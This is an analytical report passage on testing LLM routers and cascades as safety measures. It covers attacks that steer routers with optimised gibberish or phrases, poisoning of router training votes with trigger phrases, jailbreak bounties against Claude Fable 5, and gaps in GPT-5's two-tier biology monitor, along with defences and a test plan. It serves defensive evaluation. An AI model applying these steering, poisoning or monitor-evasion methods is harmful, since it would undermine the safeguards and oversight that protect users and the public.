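Zhang and colleagues scored each router by how much of the gap between random and perfect choices it closed, over a range of costs. On security requests from familiar sources, SCRouter closed 72% of the gap, and the best router that used a single measure of quality closed 39%. On requests from new sources, SCRouter fell to 47%, the single-measure router fell to almost zero, and four others did worse than random. This suggests that the underlying problem had not gone away by late 2026, although it isn't a replication of Kassem and colleagues because the requests and scoring are different.

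SCRouter's drop came from its classifier, which recognised 99.6% of security requests from familiar sources but only 74.2% from new ones. The router therefore treated about a quarter of the security requests from new sources as ordinary requests. Zhang and colleagues describe the router as "not a safety guarantee".

Bhatti and Vaddina's results are more discouraging. They tested whether a safety router does better than sending every request to the one model that looked safest on the training data. Using a benchmark of 393 harmful requests, they trained routers on some categories of harm and tested them on others. Routers choosing between two models produced harmful answers to about 22.3% of requests on average, compared with 23.0% for the single model. In most cases the router had learned to send everything to that single model.

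When the test requests came from the same categories as the training requests, the router did much better. It beat even a single model picked with hindsight, by about 2.4 percentage points. So a developer can make a safety router look good by testing it on the kinds of harm it was trained on. A fair test keeps some categories out of the training data and includes the single safest model as a comparison. However, the least harmful of the 44 models in the benchmark refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

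### How a cascade lets harmful answers through

A cascade needs a slightly different test because the weak model has already answered by the time the system decides whether to call the strong one. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) describes the usual aim as keeping requests on the weak model when it is confident and passing uncertain ones to the strong model.

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) calls token-level confidence, the probability a model assigned to the words it wrote, the established signal for deciding whether to pass a request to a stronger model. If the first model is very confident in its instructions for picking a lock, the request never reaches the stronger model, which might have refused it. Checking whether several answers agree has the same weakness, because a model can give the same harmful instructions five times.

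There is also a less obvious way to fail. A test of quality may reject a refusal because it doesn't answer the question. The cascade then passes the harmful request to a more capable model, giving the user a second chance at a better answer. The failure rate has a part for each route:

cascade's failure rate = P(weak answer is unsafe and accepted) + P(request is passed on) × P(strong answer is unsafe, given that it was passed on)

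Suppose that a weak model gives unsafe answers to 100 of 1,000 harmful requests and refuses the other 900. The test accepts 90 of the unsafe answers because they are fluent and confident. It sends the other 10 requests to the strong model, along with 180 whose refusals it scores as unhelpful. If the strong model fails on 1% of those 190 requests, it adds about two more unsafe answers. The cascade then fails on about 9.2% of all the requests, compared with 10% for the weak model alone and 1% for the strong model alone. These numbers are invented, but the result will be similar whenever the test accepts most of the weak model's unsafe answers.

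Bhatti and Vaddina's experiments gave similar results. They found 13 cascades that reduced harm for the same planned budget without losing usefulness. In 12 of them, the reduction came from choosing a good cheap model, not from passing requests on. In the thirteenth, passing requests on cut harm by 5.68 percentage points. A tester should record how often the cascade accepts unsafe answers and how often it passes on refusals. The natural fix is to have the cascade return an answer only if the answer is both good enough and safe.

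### OpenAI's two-tier biology monitor

Safety checks often have two stages too, also to reduce cost. OpenAI's biology monitor for GPT-5 starts with a fast classifier that flags conversations about biology. A slower reasoning model then checks whether the flagged content is dangerous enough to block. If the classifier misses a conversation about biology, the reasoning model never checks it.

OpenAI reported a recall of 0.960 for the classifier and 0.838 for the reasoning model. Recall is the share of relevant cases a detector catches. If the two miss cases independently, both catch 0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.80 of dangerous cases, so about one in five gets through. The independence assumption matters little, because the combined figure would be 0.84 if the misses overlapped completely and still 0.80 if they never overlapped.

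The two figures also come from different test sets, which is a bigger problem. The classifier's 0.960 is for telling biology from other topics, and most biology conversations are harmless. The reasoning model's 0.838 is for a deliberately difficult set that included jailbreaks an earlier version had missed. Its recall on typical dangerous requests is probably higher, while the classifier might do worse on a request disguised as something other than biology, so the 0.80 is only a rough guide. OpenAI also took both figures from its earlier product, ChatGPT agent, and did not retest the monitor for GPT-5 because the monitoring models were the same.

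Including the model's own refusals in the estimate requires another test set. It also assumes that prompts that draw unsafe answers from the model are no more likely than others to get past the monitor. On hard biology prompts, gpt-5-thinking gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time, and under that assumption, if the monitor missed a fifth of those, about 1.5% would reach the user. A LessWrong post, *chatgpt agent evals and safeguards*, notes that OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT agent also came from separate sets, two for the model's training and another for the monitor.

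Running real attacks against all the layers gives better evidence. Testers on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts to get bioweapons help from gpt-5-thinking and reported 277 successes. OpenAI checked 60 examples and found that the monitor would have blocked 58. It attributed the other two to grading errors. That rate is far better than 80%. But the UK AI Security Institute, which had inside information about the safeguards, found one jailbreak that got past every layer. OpenAI said it was fixing the problem and that developing such an attack would normally have led to a ban.

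The router also matters for monitoring. OpenAI said the monitor covered all traffic to gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini, including the pro setting, but did not mention gpt-5-main. Presumably it thought gpt-5-main was not capable enough to need it. If so, a dangerous biology question that the router judged easy would have gone to a model without the monitor, and the argument that this was safe would have depended on gpt-5-main's lack of ability. The later GPT-5.6 has a two-tier monitor on every conversation, covering cybersecurity as well as biology, according to a blog post by the security vendor NeuralTrust.

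### When the weaker model does better

OpenAI's results for gpt-5-thinking and its mini version show why it is a bad idea to save work by assuming that the smaller model in each pair is less capable and refuses less reliably, and testing only one of them for each kind of risk.

| Test | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hard biology prompts written by experts, share of answers not unsafe | 0.921 | 0.936 |
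| Risky biology prompts resembling real use, share of answers not unsafe | 0.957 | 0.968 |
| Simulated network attacks solved without hints | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Short factual questions answered correctly | 55% | 22% |
| Short factual questions answered wrongly | 40% | 26% |
| Hard health questions, score | 46.2% | 40.3% |

The mini model scored much lower on factual questions, but it also gave fewer wrong answers because it declined to answer more often. It was slightly better at avoiding unsafe answers about biology. That difference could be due to chance, which can't be ruled out because OpenAI did not publish the number of prompts. If the two models' results were independent, a gap between 0.936 and 0.921 would need about 2,300 prompts per model to pass the usual test of statistical significance. The mini model also did better on the second set of prompts, which makes chance a little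 less likely. Neither set gives any sign that the smaller model was worse.

More surprisingly, the mini model did better than gpt-5-thinking at network attacks. In this test, called a cyber range, a model has to break into a simulated computer network from start to finish. Without hints, the mini model solved one of the easier scenarios in two of 30 attempts and gpt-5-thinking never solved any, but that difference could be luck. The gap was clearer with hints. While gpt-5-thinking occasionally solved two of the easier scenarios, the mini model solved one of those consistently and two other easier ones a few times. It was also the first OpenAI model to solve a harder scenario involving an online shop. OpenAI thought this was probably because gpt-5-thinking typically produced shorter attempts.

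Neither model came close to the level that OpenAI considers a serious cybersecurity risk, so this caused no danger in 2025. But reaching ChatGPT's usage limit could have given an attacker the model that was more capable at this kind of task.

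## Testing whether users can steer the router

Users can change which model answers by using up a quota or by changing how they word a request. Such steering isn't always an attack. OpenAI invited users to ask GPT-5 to think hard, which could lead the router to pick the reasoning model. Steering threatens safety when a developer's risk claim depends on certain requests reaching certain models.

### What the attacker wants and knows

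*RerouteGuard*, a measurement study from January 2026, covers attackers with three aims: running up the operator's costs by sending simple questions to the expensive model, making answers worse by sending hard questions to the cheap model, and getting a harmful request to a model that refuses less. The third attacker is an ordinary user of the product. For the first two aims, the researchers assume an attacker who intercepts other people's messages and adds text to them. That attacker could also rewrite the questions outright, so a badly chosen model would be a minor part of the operator's problem.

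Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, describe another motive that many users might have. Suppose an app charges one cent per question because it expects a cheap model to answer most of them, while the strong model's maker charges the app three cents. A user who steers every question to the strong model pays one cent for each answer that costs the app three.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the router. Some can read its internals because it is open source, while others might see only the score it gives each request. An attacker with neither kind of access can study a different router, or ask a language model what complex questions have in common, and hope that the result carries over to the target router. Most users of a commercial product are in this last position, but its developer has full access and can run the strictest test.

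Knowing which model is answering also helps an attacker. Bhatti and Vaddina treat this knowledge as separate from the ability to influence the router, and warn that a result against one kind of attacker doesn't carry over to another. In one of their experiments, the attacker hid instructions in the output of a tool that the model was using. When the attacker knew which model it faced and chose the wording to suit, the rate at which GPT-5.4 recognised the attack fell by 19.6 percentage points. The other models recognised it as often as before. Displaying the model's name in a product gives attackers this information, but it also helps honest users.

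### How an attack finds its wording

The routers in these studies follow RouteLLM's rule and compare a score for each request with a threshold. The attacker looks for some extra text t that, when added to a request q, pushes the score to the right side of the threshold:

choose t to maximise the average over q of P(router picks the target model | t + q)

The attacker searches by trial and error, changing the text slightly, keeping the change if the score improves, and repeating. An attacker with access to the router's internals can also calculate which changes look most promising. The search can produce one text that works with almost any question, so the attacker only has to do it once. The search took Shafran and colleagues about half an hour at most on a single graphics card.

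The text this search produces is usually gibberish, and it affects the router's choice far more than the chosen model's answer. In Shafran and colleagues' tests, the strong model sometimes commented on the jumble of characters but still answered the question. Even ten random tokens, chosen without any search, moved 97% of the open-ended questions to the strong model on one router, though only 6% of the multiple-choice questions on another.

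Telling the router what to do worked less well. Shafran and colleagues tried four instructions to treat the request as complex. One router then sent every open-ended question to the strong model. But on another router, all four instructions had the opposite effect on maths, sending the weak model every question that would have gone to the strong one. These routers are classifiers that react to what a text resembles, so they don't follow instructions as a chatbot would. A router that is a general-purpose language model might follow them. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* describes instructions to the router inside a user's message as a crude but real problem.

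### Steering towards the expensive model

Most published attacks try to send requests to the stronger model. Shafran and colleagues tested the four routers released with RouteLLM on 72 open-ended questions, 100 multiple-choice questions and 100 school maths problems. They set the thresholds so that roughly half the requests would go to each model, and counted an attack as successful if it moved a request from the weak model to the strong one.

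When the attacker could optimise against the target router, the success rate averaged about 94%, ranging from 73% to 100% depending on the router and the type of question. No request moved in the direction opposite to the one the attacker wanted. When the attacker had to use text developed on a different router, the average fell to 70%. On multiple-choice questions, the rate then ranged from 16% to 82%, depending on which router the text was developed on and which one was the target. Longer texts worked better, averaging 84% at five times the length.

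The attacker also got better answers. With GPT-4 as the strong model, accuracy on the maths problems rose from 62% to 86% on one router.

Shafran and colleagues then tried the same texts on commercial routers, whose workings they didn't know.

- On Unify, the texts moved between 79% and 91% of the weak model's requests upward and raised the bill by a factor of 1.7.
- On Not Diamond, they moved only 15% to 21%. This router already sent 82% of the unmodified requests to the strong model.
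- On OpenRouter, nine of the 40 texts moved every request to GPT-4o, which raised the cost more than eightfold. The others did nothing to the requests that normally went to the cheap model.

The OpenRouter result shows why a tester shouldn't report only an average. The success rate across all 40 texts was about 23%, but an attacker would reuse one of the nine that worked and succeed every time. The result is out of date because OpenRouter's automatic router now runs on technology from Not Diamond, which resisted these attacks best.

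In a later paper, *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router*, Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025) also tried to send simple questions to the strong model and succeeded up to 73% of the time. Tang and colleagues (2026) also try to reach expensive models, but they optimise text that goes after the request instead of before it. Shafran and colleagues had found that the position made little difference on most of their tests. Tang and colleagues' paper, *Route to Rome Attack*, appeared at ACL 2026, a leading conference on language processing, and its code is public, so developers can try the attack on their own routers.

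Findings differ on which routers are hardest to manipulate. Lin and colleagues found that "training-free" routers, which look up similar past questions instead of learning parameters, were the most robust. Their main example is one of the four RouteLLM routers, yet Shafran and colleagues got that same router to send the strong model 90% to 100% of the requests it would otherwise have sent to the weak one. The most likely explanation is that the router resists one method of attack but not another. A developer shouldn't choose a router for its robustness if it has been tested against only one kind of attack.

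### Steering towards the less safe model

Steering requests to the weak model is usually harder than steering them to the strong one. Shafran and colleagues reversed their search to lower the router's score. On three of the four routers, this moved between 9% and 80% of the strong model's requests to the weak model. On the fourth, which uses a language model for scoring, it moved no more than 5% and mistakenly sent between 21% and 55% of the weak model's requests to the strong model.

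*RerouteGuard* gives the best comparison because it tests both directions on the same four routers and includes harmful requests. GPT-4o was the strong model and Mixtral-8x7B the weak one. The 250 harmful prompts consisted of 50 questions, each in plain form and in four kinds of jailbreak. The table shows how often requests moved to the model the attacker wanted when the attacker could see the router's scores.

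| Router | Upward, maths | Downward, maths | Downward, harmful prompts | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier (BERT) | 98.6% | 74.2% | 23.4% | 45.2% → 52.4% |
| Matrix factorisation | 99.2% | 94.8% | 92.4% | 42.8% → 73.4% |
| Similarity to past questions | 89.6% | 71.4% | 44.8% | 45.2% → 58.9% |
| Language-model scorer | 85.8% | 10.4% | 8.7% | 40.4% → 39.5% |

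Across every combination of router and attack method that the study lists, the average success rate was about 80% for upward steering on maths, 47% for downward steering on maths and 33% for downward steering on harmful prompts. The paper's conclusion gives an average of over 80%, which fits the attacks on cost but greatly overstates the success of the attacks on safety.

The researchers suggest that most of the routers were harder to steer down than up because extra text, especially text full of rare words, makes a request look more complicated, which pushes it towards the strong model whatever the attacker intended. But one of the four routers was almost as easy to steer down as up, so a developer can't assume that its own router is resistant.

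The change of model accounts for nearly all of the extra harm. On these prompts, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers 10.4% of the time and Mixtral 76%. With the matrix-factorisation router, the attack raised Mixtral's share of the prompts from 50% to 96.2%. If the added text had no effect on the models themselves, the product would fail on 0.962 × 76% + 0.038 × 10.4% ≈ 73.5% of the prompts. The researchers measured 73.4%. So a good approximation is:

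rise in unsafe answers = increase in the weak model's share × (weak model's failure rate − strong model's failure rate)

In this case, steering 46.2% of requests across a 65.6-point gap between the models would add about 30 percentage points (0.462 × 65.6). The gap between GPT-5's fast and reasoning models on jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime was only 6.1 points, so steering the same share of requests would add about 2.8 points. The potential harm from downward steering depends at least as much on the gap between the models as on how easily users can steer the router.

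These experiments started from an artificial split, because the researchers set each threshold so that half the harmful prompts went to GPT-4o. At their default settings, the RouteLLM routers that Kassem and colleagues tested sent between 52% and about 96% of unmodified harmful requests to the weak model. An attacker would gain little by steering harmful requests to the weak model in a product that already sends most of them there.

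Steering and jailbreaking can also interfere with each other. In the *RerouteGuard* tests, text added to steer the router worked best on short, readable harmful prompts. On two of the routers, it had almost no effect on prompts that wrapped the request in layers of fiction, presumably because the long story outweighed the added text. An attacker who needs such a story to get past a model's refusals may therefore have less control over which model receives it.

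### When upward steering is the safety problem

For most requests, a user who steers the router to the strongest model costs the operator money but harms nobody else. Steering matters for safety when that model can help with something dangerous that the other models can't. In the invented example used earlier, the strong model refused more reliably, but a request sent to it was still more than twice as likely to lead to a successful attack, so an attacker who knew this would try to get requests routed to that model.

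Upward steering is also useful to an attacker who splits a project between models, as Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt did in their experiments with insecure code. The strong model's part looks harmless, so the attacker has no refusal to overcome. The only obstacle is that the router may classify the question as too easy for the strong model. Steering works best in this upward direction, but none of the steering studies described here measured how well it works for split projects.

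A developer shouldn't base a claim about dangerous capability on the router sending few dangerous requests to the strongest model, because users may be able to steer the router. In ChatGPT, a user could reach GPT-5's stronger model without an attack, just by asking it to think hard. The developer has to assume that anyone who wants the strongest model can get it, and show that the model's own safeguards are good enough. Steering a request to GPT-5's stronger model did at least bring the attacker under OpenAI's biology monitor, which may not have covered the fast model.

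If a product uses a safety classifier to move flagged requests off its strongest model, users have to get past the classifier to stay on that model. Testing whether they can do this requires different tests.

### The report about GPT-5

In August 2025, the month OpenAI launched GPT-5, the security company Adversa AI published a report of downward steering in ChatGPT under the name PROMISQROUTE. According to *RerouteGuard*, the attacker put a short request for a fast reply before a harmful question. The router then picked a cheaper and less secure model, which gave the harmful answer.

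The mechanism is plausible because OpenAI listed the user's explicit intent among the router's inputs, and asking for speed is about as explicit as asking it to think hard. But one harmful answer wouldn't prove that the added words had changed the router's choice. They might have affected the reply without changing which model produced it, or the router might have picked the fast model anyway, since most questions went there. An outsider who can see only the chat window would struggle to distinguish these explanations.

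The report is best treated as a vendor's claim, since Adversa AI works in AI security and has a commercial interest in new kinds of vulnerability. *RerouteGuard* gives no success rate for the attack, includes no test of GPT-5, and cites neither a reply from OpenAI nor an independent replication. To settle the matter, someone would have to send a set of harmful questions many times, with and without the added words, and record which model answered, which OpenAI could have done with its logs.

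Even perfect steering would not have been a jailbreak in itself. On OpenAI's jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime, it would have raised the failure rate from 0.5% to 6.6%. That would have helped an attacker, but most attempts would still have failed.

### Poisoning a router that learns from its users

An attacker can also corrupt the data a router learns from. Lin and colleagues point out that routers often train on people's ratings of answers, such as the votes on Chatbot Arena, and that anyone can submit dishonest ones. The attacker could vote for a particular model whenever a question contains a chosen phrase. A router trained on those votes may learn to send any request with that phrase to that model, while behaving normally on everything else. Ordinary testing won't reveal this backdoor unless a test request contains the phrase, and false ratings are hard to spot because honest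 people disagree about which answer is better.

In the most vulnerable cases in their experiments, backdoor attacks succeeded 97.9% of the time, compared with 73% for their attacks on finished routers. A developer also needs to know how many false ratings it would take to affect its own router. RouteLLM learned mainly from about 80,000 votes. A product with hundreds of millions of users might collect that many quickly, which would give a small group of attackers less influence.

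Poisoning matters for routers like GPT-5's, which OpenAI continuously trained on users' preferences and their decisions to switch models. The research gives little guidance about such routers. According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, published in November 2026, none of the systems it reviews deals with poisoning, because all train on a fixed set of data.

The same review describes how a router's mistakes can reinforce themselves without any attacker. If the router usually sends one type of question to a model that handles it badly, later rounds of training contain few examples of another model doing better, so the router keeps making the same mistake. Users could cause a similar problem with harmful requests. If people switch models after a refusal and stay with the one that complies, a router that learns from those switches may start sending similar requests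 to the compliant model. Thousands of people acting separately could thus have the same effect as a poisoning attack. Developers could reduce this risk by excluding requests flagged by a safety classifier from the router's training data, and by rerunning a fixed set of harmful requests after each round of training.

### Filters and detectors

The most obvious defence against gibberish is to filter it out by its perplexity, which measures how improbable a piece of text is according to a language model. Optimised text usually has a very high perplexity. In an example from Shafran and colleagues, a perplexity filter caught 97% of the steered maths questions and wrongly flagged 3% of the ordinary ones. When they changed the search to aim for ordinary perplexity as well, the same filter caught none of the steered questions. This change weakened the attack in some cases. Success on multiple-choice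 questions fell from 90% to 59% on one router and from 100% to 66% on another, but success on open-ended questions stayed at 98% or more on three of the four routers.

*RerouteGuard* compares a wider range of defences, using simple questions that the attacker tries to steer upward.

| Defence | Attack success, averaged for each of the four routers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93–100% | |
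| Majority vote of four routers | 100% | The same text fools most of them |
| Llama Guard, Meta's filter for unsafe content | 46–50% | Little better than guessing |
| Perplexity filter | 43–47% | Misses text that reads naturally |
| Prompt Guard, Meta's filter for jailbreaks and injected instructions | 4–5% | Flags nearly all ordinary requests too |
| The RerouteGuard detector | 0% | See below |

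Combining these routers by majority vote adds little protection, because text developed for one often works on the others, so an attacker often doesn't need a separate text for each.

The researchers built the RerouteGuard detector for this task. A small neural network pairs each new request with four ordinary ones and classifies whether each pair belongs together. If most of the pairs do not, the detector blocks the request. This takes about nine milliseconds, much less than any of the four routers takes to choose a model.

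The detector's perfect score is limited evidence, because the attack texts in the test were new but came from the same three methods as those in the training data. When the researchers let the attacker optimise against the detector's internals as well as the router's, between 26% and 32% of attempts succeeded. An attacker who could see only the detector's scores still failed. The published tests of the detector also cover only attempts to steer requests to a stronger model, so there is no result for the attack that matters most for refusals, steering a harmful request to a weaker model.

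False alarms could be a bigger practical problem. The researchers report an average false alarm rate of under 2.5% in one place and under 4% in another, and the detector was right about 96% of genuinely complex questions. If one request in 10,000 is a steering attempt, a 2.5% rate would flag about 250 innocent requests for every real attempt. Blocking them all would annoy many people to stop an attack that often costs the operator only a few cents.

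The operator could instead let flagged requests through but bypass the router. Shafran and colleagues suggest sending them all to the weak model. This works well against people who want expensive answers for less, but it would be a mistake against someone with a harmful request, who could reliably reach the weak model by adding gibberish. If a product needs protection against both, flagged requests should go to whichever model is safest for the harm in question.

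Shafran and colleagues also discuss monitoring users instead of texts, by finding accounts that reach the strong model unusually often and raising the threshold for them. But some of those users will just have hard questions, and an attacker can open new accounts. The method also doesn't help against downward steering, because a user whose requests mostly go to the cheap model looks like everyone else. Paraphrasing each request with a language model would probably remove the strange text, but it adds a model call per request and may make the answers worse. Shafran and colleagues didn't test either idea.

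### The same safeguards on every route

A more reliable defence against downward steering is to close the gap between the models' failure rates. If Mixtral had refused as reliably as GPT-4o, the attack that moved 92% of the harmful prompts would have added almost nothing to the product's failure rate, and the operator wouldn't have needed to detect it.

Giving the models equal average failure rates doesn't fully protect against users who steer the router. If two models each fail on 5% of prompts, but on different ones, an attacker who can reach both can succeed on up to 10%. Applying the same filter to both models' answers helps more, because it can block a harmful answer from either model. GPT-5.6 reportedly has a monitor on every conversation, which is a step in this direction.

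Applying the same safeguards to every route adds cost to the cheap one, where operators least want to spend money. A two-stage monitor like OpenAI's reduces that cost. Applying equal safeguards still seems a better use of effort than trying to make the router impossible to fool, because a detector of attacks on the router has to recognise new attacks as people invent them, while a filter on answers only has to recognise harmful content.

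Nothing similar works for upward steering, because two models that refuse the same requests can still differ greatly in capability. The safeguards on the strongest model therefore have to be good enough for every user of the product.

### A test plan with a success rate for each direction

A developer can test steering with the same list of models and the same logs that it needs for testing the models themselves.

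1. Find every way to change the model without fooling the router. These might include a menu, a usage limit, or a documented phrase such as asking the product to think hard. If one of them always works, the attacker's success rate for reaching that model is already 100%.
2. Choose two sets of requests. Harmful requests test whether steering down gets more unsafe answers. Hard but innocent-looking parts of dangerous projects test whether steering up gives an attacker more capable help.
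3. Send every request unchanged several times and record which model answers. A request that already goes to the attacker's preferred model can't count as a success.
4. Try to move the rest with plain wording, meaningless text, published attacks, and text optimised against the router's own scores. Repeat some of the attempts over several turns of conversation.
5. Pick the best texts on half of the requests and measure them on the other half. Picking and measuring on the same requests would exaggerate the result.
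6. Send the altered requests directly to each model as well. This shows whether an unsafe answer came from the change of model or from the effect of the new wording on the model that would have answered anyway.

The two success rates have different denominators:

upward success rate = requests moved from the weak model to the strong one / requests that started on the weak model

downward success rate = requests moved from the strong model to the weak one / requests that started on the strong model

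With more than two models, the developer can calculate a success rate for each model an attacker might want to reach. The developer should report each rate with what the attacker knew, how many tries they had, and how many requests moved the wrong way. Results for downward steering should also include the rate of unsafe answers before and after steering, and results for upward steering should include how much further the attacker got with the dangerous task. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a 92% success rate means a larger bill or a serious safety failure.

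Failing to find an attack doesn't show that none exists. If 100 suitable requests all stay where they are, the true success rate for that attack could still be about 3%, and a better attack might do much more. So it is worth calculating what would happen if someone found one. Bhatti and Vaddina define an attacker who can force a fraction α of requests onto the cheap model of a cascade. For a product with two models, the same idea gives:

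failure rate under steering = (1 − α) × normal failure rate + α × weak model's failure rate

In the GPT-5 example in which only a tenth of the jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime normally go to the fast model, the failure rate is 1.1%. It would rise to about 3.9% if an attacker could control half of the routing decisions, and to 6.6% with complete control. A developer that can accept a 6.6% failure rate for this kind of harm doesn't need the router to resist downward steering.

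## Testing a router used as a safeguard

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, relies on routing for safety. The product's most dangerous model is also the one users want, and safety classifiers determine which requests it may not answer.

### What happens to a flagged request

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two versions of one model, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which have the same weights and so the same underlying abilities. Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted partners, starting with organisations that defend critical software. Fable 5 is available to everyone and has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a rival model).

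At launch, a request for help with a cyberattack went through these steps in the Claude app.

1. The user sent the request to Fable 5.
2. A probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, screened it along with all other traffic.
3. If the probe found it suspicious, a separate language model examined the conversation. The two verdicts together decided whether to block Fable 5.
4. If they blocked it, the app sent the request to Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model, and told the user.

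The block can come before Fable 5 has written anything or partway through its answer. A tester therefore has to check what Fable 5 wrote before the block, as well as log which model was chosen. For GPT-5's router, logging the choice of model is enough.

The default is different in Anthropic's API, which many businesses use to call the model from their own software. The table draws on Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and, for developers, its *Refusals and fallback*.

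| | Claude apps | API |
|---|---|---|
| Default after a block | An Opus model answers | Nobody answers, and the response gives a category such as "cyber" |
| Other settings | The user can turn switching off, and a block then pauses the conversation | The developer can turn on Anthropic's recommended fallback or name up to three permitted models |
| How to tell which model answered | A notice and a label on the answer | The response names the model |
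| The next message | Stays on Opus until the user switches back | With fallback on, usually goes straight to the fallback model for about an hour |

A safety result for either the app or the API doesn't automatically hold for the other. By default, Opus answers a flagged request in the app, whereas the API returns a refusal. Businesses using the API may also choose different fallback models.

### Splitting the claim into parts

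Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. For this to be true and reassuring, the classifiers have to catch dangerous requests, Opus 4.8 has to be safe enough to answer them, and Anthropic has to notice people who keep trying. For a single dangerous request, the expected harm is:

expected harm = P(missed) × P(Fable 5 helps, given a miss) × harm from Fable 5's help + P(caught) × P(Opus 4.8 helps, given a catch) × harm from Opus 4.8's help

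If the API refuses flagged requests and has no fallback, the second product is zero. Monitoring doesn't appear in the formula because it limits how many requests an attacker can make.

The classifier and the fallback model need separate tests, because a good result on one doesn't make up for a failure in the other. The router gives little protection if the classifier rarely fires or if the fallback model is also dangerous.

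### Do the classifiers catch the request?

Routers used as safeguards catch nearly everything when users don't try to hide what they are doing. In ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. But they took 27 turns on average to do so, out of a maximum of 300, and the stronger model did the work until then.

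Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that Fable 5 made no progress on cyber evaluations when a flag stopped it and no other model took over. In the app, however, Opus 4.8 takes over the same conversation and can build on what Fable 5 wrote before the flag, which may have been harmless groundwork. The weaker model did much the same in Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt's experiments with insecure code.

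Anthropic did not publish separate cyber scores for Fable 5. It reasoned that the classifiers fired consistently on all its cyber tests, so the product must perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8. This is probably close to the truth, but it is an inference. A direct test would run the whole product with switching turned on and compare it with Opus 4.8 alone. If the product did better, the turns Fable 5 handled before a classifier flagged the conversation were useful to an attacker.

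Deliberate attacks are a harder test. Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks that work on a specific task from universal jailbreaks, which unlock most or all cyber tasks at once. At launch, it announced that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for successful attacks, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours.

Most of the 1,000 hours of testing were spent on Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. Anthropic ran two competitions with Gray Swan. Participants in the public one attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, and only the smaller, private one used Fable 5 itself. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported the hours as testing of Fable 5, an easy mistake to make from the launch announcement.

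| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
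| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier method | Exploited a flaw in Firefox, no universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | Completed 5% of short tasks |

None of the 2,000 private submissions succeeded. That would put the true success rate below about 0.15% if the submissions were independent, but they weren't. The participants also worked under restrictions that real attackers don't have. They had no API access, so they couldn't automate their attacks heavily, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block, whereas Anthropic advises blocked users in the app to edit the message and try again.

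The UK AI Security Institute's result is the most worrying in the table because it concerns Fable 5 itself. The institute could not reliably get complete long attacks, but it was still working on the method when Anthropic launched the product. It also warned that its results were interim and that the time it had spent did not measure how robust the safeguards were compared with others.

Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be unbreakable. The results fit that expectation reasonably well. "No universal jailbreak" does not mean that nobody could get through.

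Hours of testing are also weaker evidence when attackers invent new methods. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's approach had survived more than 1,700 hours of attack without a universal jailbreak by January 2026. The next month, the UK institute developed a more powerful technique, Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Trajectory Labs spent about five days applying it to the new safeguards and got answers to some individual requests but found no universal jailbreak. This test is better evidence about the new safeguards than another thousand hours of testing with older methods would have been.

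### Is Opus 4.8 safe enough to answer?

Opus 4.8 is much worse than Mythos 5 at some cyber tasks and nearly as good at others. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without safeguards to find out what the shared model could do.

| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Building a working exploit from Firefox crashes | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| Steps completed towards exploits in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% |
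| Finding a flaw in open-source software and developing it into a serious one | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

The fallback to Opus 4.8 therefore offers a lot of protection against someone who wants a new browser exploit, but very little against someone who wants to reproduce a known flaw.

Opus 4.8 is also easier than Fable 5 to persuade to help with hacking. Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 that rarely refuses, and had it try to use each model to complete short, mostly simple hacking tasks. The attacker could restart or rewind whenever the target model blocked it. It completed 5% of the tasks with Fable 5 and 57% with Opus 4.8 under Opus 4.8's normal safeguards.

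The 5% figure is accurate for Fable 5 but would be far too low for the product as a whole, because an attacker could choose Opus 4.8 from the menu and succeed on at least 57% of these tasks. Anthropic's claim still holds because it is about what the stronger model adds, and Opus 4.8 was already available. But if Opus 4.8 was too dangerous to release, sending flagged requests to it doesn't make Fable 5 safe.

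Outside cybersecurity, the fallback model, Opus 4.8, looks slightly safer than Fable 5. On a broad set of harmful requests sent through the API without extra instructions, Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers 2.5% of the time and Fable 5 did so 3.1% of the time. In the app, the rates were 1.2% and 1.5%. The less capable model therefore refused slightly more reliably, whereas OpenAI found the opposite for GPT-5's fast and reasoning models on jailbreaks.

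Biology needs a separate assessment. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons, although it concluded that the model did not meet its threshold for replacing world-class specialists. In one exercise with a harmless aim, two of three teams of general biologists using the model outperformed all three teams that included specialists. The fallback has to remove that advantage, and a low rate of harmful answers to ordinary requests does not show that it does. Repeating the exercise with teams using Fable 5 with its safeguards on, and again with teams using Opus alone, would test this.

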